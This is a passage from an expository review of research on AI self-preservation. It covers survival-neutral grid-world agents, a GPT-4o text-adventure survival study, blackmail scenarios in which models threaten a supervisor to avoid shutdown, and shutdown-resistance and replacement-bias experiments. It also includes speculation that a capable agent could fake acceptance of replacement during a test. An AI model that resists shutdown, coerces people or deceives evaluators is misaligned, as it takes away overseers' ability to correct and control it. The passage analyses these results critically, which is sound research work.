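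A more thorough remedy is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this indifference can make agents miss coins they could have collected. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The extra time lets it collect both coins, but a fully neutral agent would press the button only half the time, even if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

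This remedy cannot work for a survival agent, though it may work for others. A survival agent cares only about how long it survives, so if it stopped caring about that, it would have no preferences left.

### Agents trained to survive a story

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave agents a survival goal and examined how ethically they behaved in danger. The agents played a text adventure in which GPT-4o, a language model, wrote each scene and offered four choices. A separate instance of GPT-4o decided whether each choice led to survival or death, and scored the choice's ethics on a scale where love was 100, self-preservation 50 and cruelty 0.

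Two of the three agents were neural networks that estimated the chance of surviving each choice and picked the choice with the highest chance. One network learned through NEAT, an evolutionary method, and the other through stochastic variational inference (SVI), a statistical method. The third agent was another instance of GPT-4o, which summarised its past scenes into general principles. Each agent played 500 scenes at each of three rising levels of danger, then 300 test scenes that mixed all three. The ethical scores were part of the networks' input but never counted as rewards.

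| Agent | Correlation of ethical score with danger | Correlation of prediction error with danger |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.030 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | −0.597 |

The correlations do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the SVI agent resorted to unethical behaviour as danger rose. None of the agents' ethical scores fell with danger. The only statistically significant change was a small rise for GPT-4o, with danger accounting for about 1% of the variation in its scores. The SVI agent did get worse at predicting which choices were deadly as danger rose.

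Some correlations between the agents' choices and their survival are a weaker sign of trouble. For the SVI agent, exploiting others correlated slightly with survival (0.15), as did apathy (0.12). But Waldner and Miikkulainen tested 21 such correlations, and neither of these would remain significant after a standard correction for that number of tests. The clearer correlations were in the opposite direction, with cruelty linked to death for both the SVI agent and GPT-4o, and honesty linked to survival for GPT-4o.

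Whether ethical behaviour helped an agent survive depended largely on the game itself. During training at medium danger, the choices that led to survival had an average ethical score of 51.5, compared with 41.7 for the fatal ones. At high danger the averages were 50.0 and 49.4. An agent that cared only about surviving therefore had a reason to behave well at medium danger and almost none at high danger. The experiment does not show that a survival goal makes agents worse as danger rises. GPT-4o's success as a player is also hard to interpret, because the same model wrote the scenes and decided who lived.

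### Self-preservation in language models

Researchers have tested whether language models protect themselves even though companies do not build them to be survival agents. Thorstad recounts a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, placed in a fictional scenario, learned from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites later tests of 16 models in similar scenarios, with blackmail rates as high as 96%.

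A wish to survive is only one possible explanation. The same paper cites a study by Gomez in which two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, used sensitive information coercively although nothing threatened them or their goals. The models may have been playing a part, since blackmail is an obvious plot for a story with a secret and a deadline. However, models in the 16-model tests blackmailed more often when they treated the scenario as real in their written reasoning.

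More recent models may not repeat the behaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario with the published prompt template and the same tools. Every model clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, every complete answer was a refusal, and the answers that ran out of space were also refusing. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. The refusals may reflect better training in general or training on these well-known examples, and the replication does not distinguish between the two.

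#### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad calls the study the most comprehensive of its kind.

However, the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them that shutdown took priority. When the researchers told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown came before any other instruction.

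Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further for three leading models. Resistance to shutdown disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model whose main goal was survival should have resisted more after being told this. The result fits a model that was trying to finish its task and had misunderstood what its users wanted.

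#### Replacement and danger

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models resisted being replaced by a successor, with less reassuring results. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised this bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the current model lowered the bias by 8.7 points in a standard model and 16.5 in one that reasons at length. General instructions to be honest and harmless had no measurable effect, and some bias remained even when the prompt commanded the models to accept replacement.

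The paper interprets this persistence as a sign of a robust objective that competes with safety instructions. That is possible, but part of the effect depends on wording, because changing a label changed the results considerably. The labels also changed what counted as "me". A model that treats a fine-tuned successor as a continuation of itself has less reason to resist the change, much as an agent that counts any copy as itself can lose one copy and still survive.

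In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models controlled agents that needed energy to stay alive in a simulated world. Some agents had to fetch treasure from the north, through a zone of lethal poison. Agents running on GPT-4o often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents mostly headed straight for the treasure. The researchers counted sideways and backward moves near the poison as hesitation. But an agent that cared only about the treasure might make the same moves while looking for a safer route, since it would fail the task if it died. The models may also have been imitating human writing, in which characters usually try not to die.

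Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments by several laboratories and attributes the models' self-preserving behaviour to goals combined with tools and awareness of their situation. On this reading, the models are closer to Omohundro's chess robot than to a survival agent.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious verdict in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated each of 19 studies on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and would generalise to real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on generalising to real use. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about the much more capable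 systems of late 2026.

### Telling a final goal from a useful one

An experimenter can separate the two kinds of self-preservation by making survival conflict with the task. If a chess agent learns that a better player will replace it, it should accept replacement if its goal is for the games to be won, and refuse if its goal is to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's replacement prompt was roughly such a test, and the models accepted. But a capable agent that suspected a test could accept in order to avoid actually being replaced.

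Altman argues that behaviour alone cannot reliably distinguish the two. He looked for a difference in a statistical model of what agents do. He recorded 30 grid-world agents of each kind and fed the records to a *quantum Boltzmann machine*, here an ordinary computer program that uses mathematics from quantum physics to summarise data in hidden variables. He split the hidden variables into two halves and calculated the entropy of one half. He hypothesised that a terminal survival goal would link the halves more strongly and so raise the entropy.

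The entropy averaged 0.381 higher for the agents with survival as their final goal, and the full procedure, which included several other checks, classified every agent correctly. When Altman mixed the two goals in 11 proportions, the entropy rose almost in line with the weight on survival. The method did less well against agents chosen to confuse it. It wrongly flagged 40% of a control group that behaved very unpredictably, and it only partly resisted agents that imitated the other kind. Altman also requires at least 100 records of each kind of agent for reliable use.

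His formula has a further problem that he does not discuss. The energy of the hidden variables is

$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j$$

where $v$ is the recorded behaviour, $h_j$ is the $j$th hidden variable, $a_j(v)$ is the pull that the behaviour exerts on it, and the last term adds quantum-style randomness of strength $\Gamma$. Every term involves a single hidden variable, and none links one variable to another. For any given record, the variables are therefore statistically independent. The entropy of one half measures only how random that half is, and cannot reveal a tie between the halves, because there is none. The number may still separate these two groups of agents, perhaps because they moved around the grid differently, but it does not show that survival is more deeply embedded in one group than in the other.
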